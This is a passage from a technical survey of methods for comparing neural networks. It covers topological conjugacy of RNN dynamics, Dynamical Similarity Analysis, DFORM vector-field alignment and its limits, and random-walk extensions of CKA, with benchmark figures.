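On CIFAR-10, distances through the classifier transferred class labels best but were worst at finding a particular image. A ten-class readout doesn't need to distinguish two photographs of the same kind of animal, so the differences between them add little to the distance. The retrieval score for this method was 0.025 and 0.047 on the two data sets with 10 classes, 0.112 with 100, 0.280 with 200 and 0.412 with 1,000. This trend is what one would expect if the readout determines which differences affect the distance, although other differences between the data sets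 may contribute, and ImageNet had twice as many anchors. On ImageNet, cosine similarity transferred labels best, so the larger invariance did not always help.

### When two dynamics are the same

In a recurrent neural network (RNN), the activations at one moment, called the state, determine how they change next. A system of this kind has a vector field, dx/dt = f(x), which attaches to each state an arrow showing the direction and speed of change. Let F_t(x) be the state that the system reaches from x after time t, and let G_t be the same for a second system. The two are topologically conjugate if a homeomorphism h satisfies

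h(F_t(x)) = G_t(h(x))

for every state x and time t. In words, following the first system and then applying h gives the same result as applying h and then following the second system.

Conjugacy allows every homeomorphism, but it can still distinguish some systems. It preserves fixed points, where the state doesn't change, and cycles, including how long they take. It also preserves attractors, the sets that nearby states approach. Distances between states can change, and so can the speed at which activations move. For example, if dx/dt = −x and y = x³, then dy/dt = 3x² · (−x) = −3y, so a system that decays towards 0 is conjugate to one that decays three times as fast. In the plane, a system that spirals into a fixed point is conjugate to one that heads straight for it. But neither is conjugate to a system that moves away from its fixed point, because a homeomorphism preserves convergence.

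Recorded states alone are not enough to test whether a homeomorphism maps one system's dynamics onto the other's, because in two or more dimensions there is a homeomorphism that maps any given list of distinct states onto any other of the same length. The comparison is informative only if it also covers unrecorded states, which requires the vector field itself or a model fitted to the recording.

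A weaker relation, topological equivalence, also ignores timing. The homeomorphism only has to carry trajectories onto trajectories in the same direction.

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for conjugacy by way of linear systems. It relies on the Koopman operator, which takes any function of the state and returns the function's value one step later. This operator is linear even if the dynamics are not. Suppose a function u satisfies u(F(x)) = λu(x), where F is one step of the first system, and h is a conjugacy to a second system with step G. Then the function u ∘ h⁻¹ satisfies the same equation for the second system:

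u(h⁻¹(G(y))) = u(F(h⁻¹(y))) = λu(h⁻¹(y))

Conjugate systems therefore have the same Koopman eigenvalues λ. According to *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025), DSA fits a linear system that approximates these eigenvalues for each network, then searches for the linear change of coordinates that makes the two fitted matrices most similar.

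In practice, the invariance depends on which functions of the state the fit includes. In the cubing example, the powers of x decay at rates 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the powers of y decay at rates 3, 6, 9 and so on. The eigenvalues agree only if the fit for y includes functions such as the cube root.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared MSA with DSA and RSA on RNNs and state-space models that had to remember two angles and reproduce them after a delay. State-space models process a sequence through linear dynamics with non-linear steps in between. For MSA, they treated time as an extra input coordinate, so the pullback metric also described how quickly the activations changed. MSA similarity reflected both the architecture and whether a network had been trained. By RSA, a trained RNN was as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one. By DSA, untrained RNNs were most similar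 to trained state-space models.

The last result looks odd but is not clearly an error, because conjugacy concerns the type of dynamics, and a trained and an untrained network may share the same type. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino regard conjugacy as most useful when attractors carry out the computation, and geometry as a useful addition when the computation happens on the way to an attractor.

### Aligning vector fields directly

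Chen and colleagues avoid the linear approximation. Their method, DFORM, searches for a diffeomorphism φ that turns one vector field, f, into another, g, up to speed:

J_φ(x) f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x)), with c(x) > 0

The left-hand side is the arrow at x after φ has moved and stretched it, and it must point the same way as the second system's arrow at φ(x). The map φ is an affine map followed by a smooth deformation that a small neural network generates. Training brings the two sets of arrows as close in direction as possible. DFORM then averages the cosine of the angle between them in each system's space and takes the lower average as the score. A score of 1 means that the trajectories match, though the systems may move along them at different speeds.

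One test compared two Van der Pol oscillators, which settle into cycles of different shapes. The average cosine in the second system's space was 0.904 with an affine map and 0.971 with a non-linear one. Other tests compared linear systems with 16 variables and restricted φ to affine maps. When both systems had the same number of growing directions and the same number of decaying ones, which makes them topologically equivalent, the score was generally above 0.8. It fell as the systems differed more in those numbers.

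The score is graded, which helps when a small change alters the topology but has little effect on behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared a two-neuron network that has a continuous line of fixed points with four altered versions. Two versions had a single stable fixed point, and the other two had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Scores were almost perfect within each pair of versions and much lower between the pairs, while the original network was fairly similar to all four. A strict test of equivalence would have classed the original as different from all of them.

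DFORM has several known weaknesses:

- **The map is not unique.** Moving every state along its own trajectory for a fixed time carries a system onto itself, so adding this step to one solution gives another. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish which state of one network corresponds to which state of the other.
- **Training can stop at a poor solution.** In some runs on RNNs, the systems matched almost perfectly near the origin, but their other fixed points were in the wrong places. Choosing the best of five runs usually solved this problem. Chen and colleagues prove that methods based on an inexact linear approximation can have the same fault, and such methods often provide no map with which to check the fixed points.
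- **A high score does not guarantee the same topology.** They compared 30 models of resting brain activity with a simple cycle. Models that contained a stable cycle scored above about 0.8, but so did some that did not.
- **The systems must have the same number of variables.** An extended version can compare a large system with a small template, but the researcher has to supply the template.

A comparison of dynamics also depends on which states are sampled. In a small enough region without fixed points, a smooth change of coordinates can turn any smooth vector field into steady motion in a straight line. All systems are equivalent in such regions, so a sample that misses the fixed points and cycles may contain little to compare.

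### Diffusion geometry

*From Layers to Networks* by Khandaita and Gerken (2026) also describes a kind of motion, but one that takes place among the inputs. Let K be a layer's table of similarities between n inputs after centring. They turn it into a table of probabilities,

P = (1/n)𝟏𝟏ᵀ + αK

where 𝟏𝟏ᵀ is the matrix of ones and α is small enough to keep every entry from being negative. Each row sums to 1, so P describes a random walk that jumps from one input to another. The power Pᵗ describes t jumps. Their multi-scale version of CKA compares two layers by their tables Pᵗ, and for t = 1 it is exactly ordinary CKA.

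The random walk does not add any invariance to homeomorphisms. Because the rows and columns of K sum to zero, the cross terms vanish and

Pᵗ = (1/n)𝟏𝟏ᵀ + αᵗKᵗ

so the method amounts to CKA with Kᵗ in place of K. For linear CKA, this raises the variance of each principal component to the power t, which gives the largest components even more weight. Its invariances are those of linear CKA. With t = 2, tripling one neuron in the four-point square lowers the score to 0.72 instead of 0.78, while the twist that swaps two corners gives 0.5 for every t.

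A second version multiplies the tables P of several layers of one network and compares the product with that of another network. This version allows a separate rotation, shift and scaling in each layer. Khandaita and Gerken tested how well the measures tracked differences in accuracy between networks trained from different seeds. The last two rows use the hardest tests from the benchmark of Ding and colleagues.

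| Networks and test | CKA | Multi-scale CKA | Multi-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2, sentiment | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-18, images | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| BERT, antonyms | 0.23 | not reported | 0.41 |
| BERT, numerical reasoning | 0.12 | not reported | 0.20 |

For the language models, combining layers helped considerably, but changing the scale of the random walk made almost no difference. The best choice of layers varied with the test, so part of the gain may come from that choice. Only a limited number of layers can be usefully combined, because the product of many random-walk tables approaches (1/n)𝟏𝟏ᵀ, which is the same for every network.
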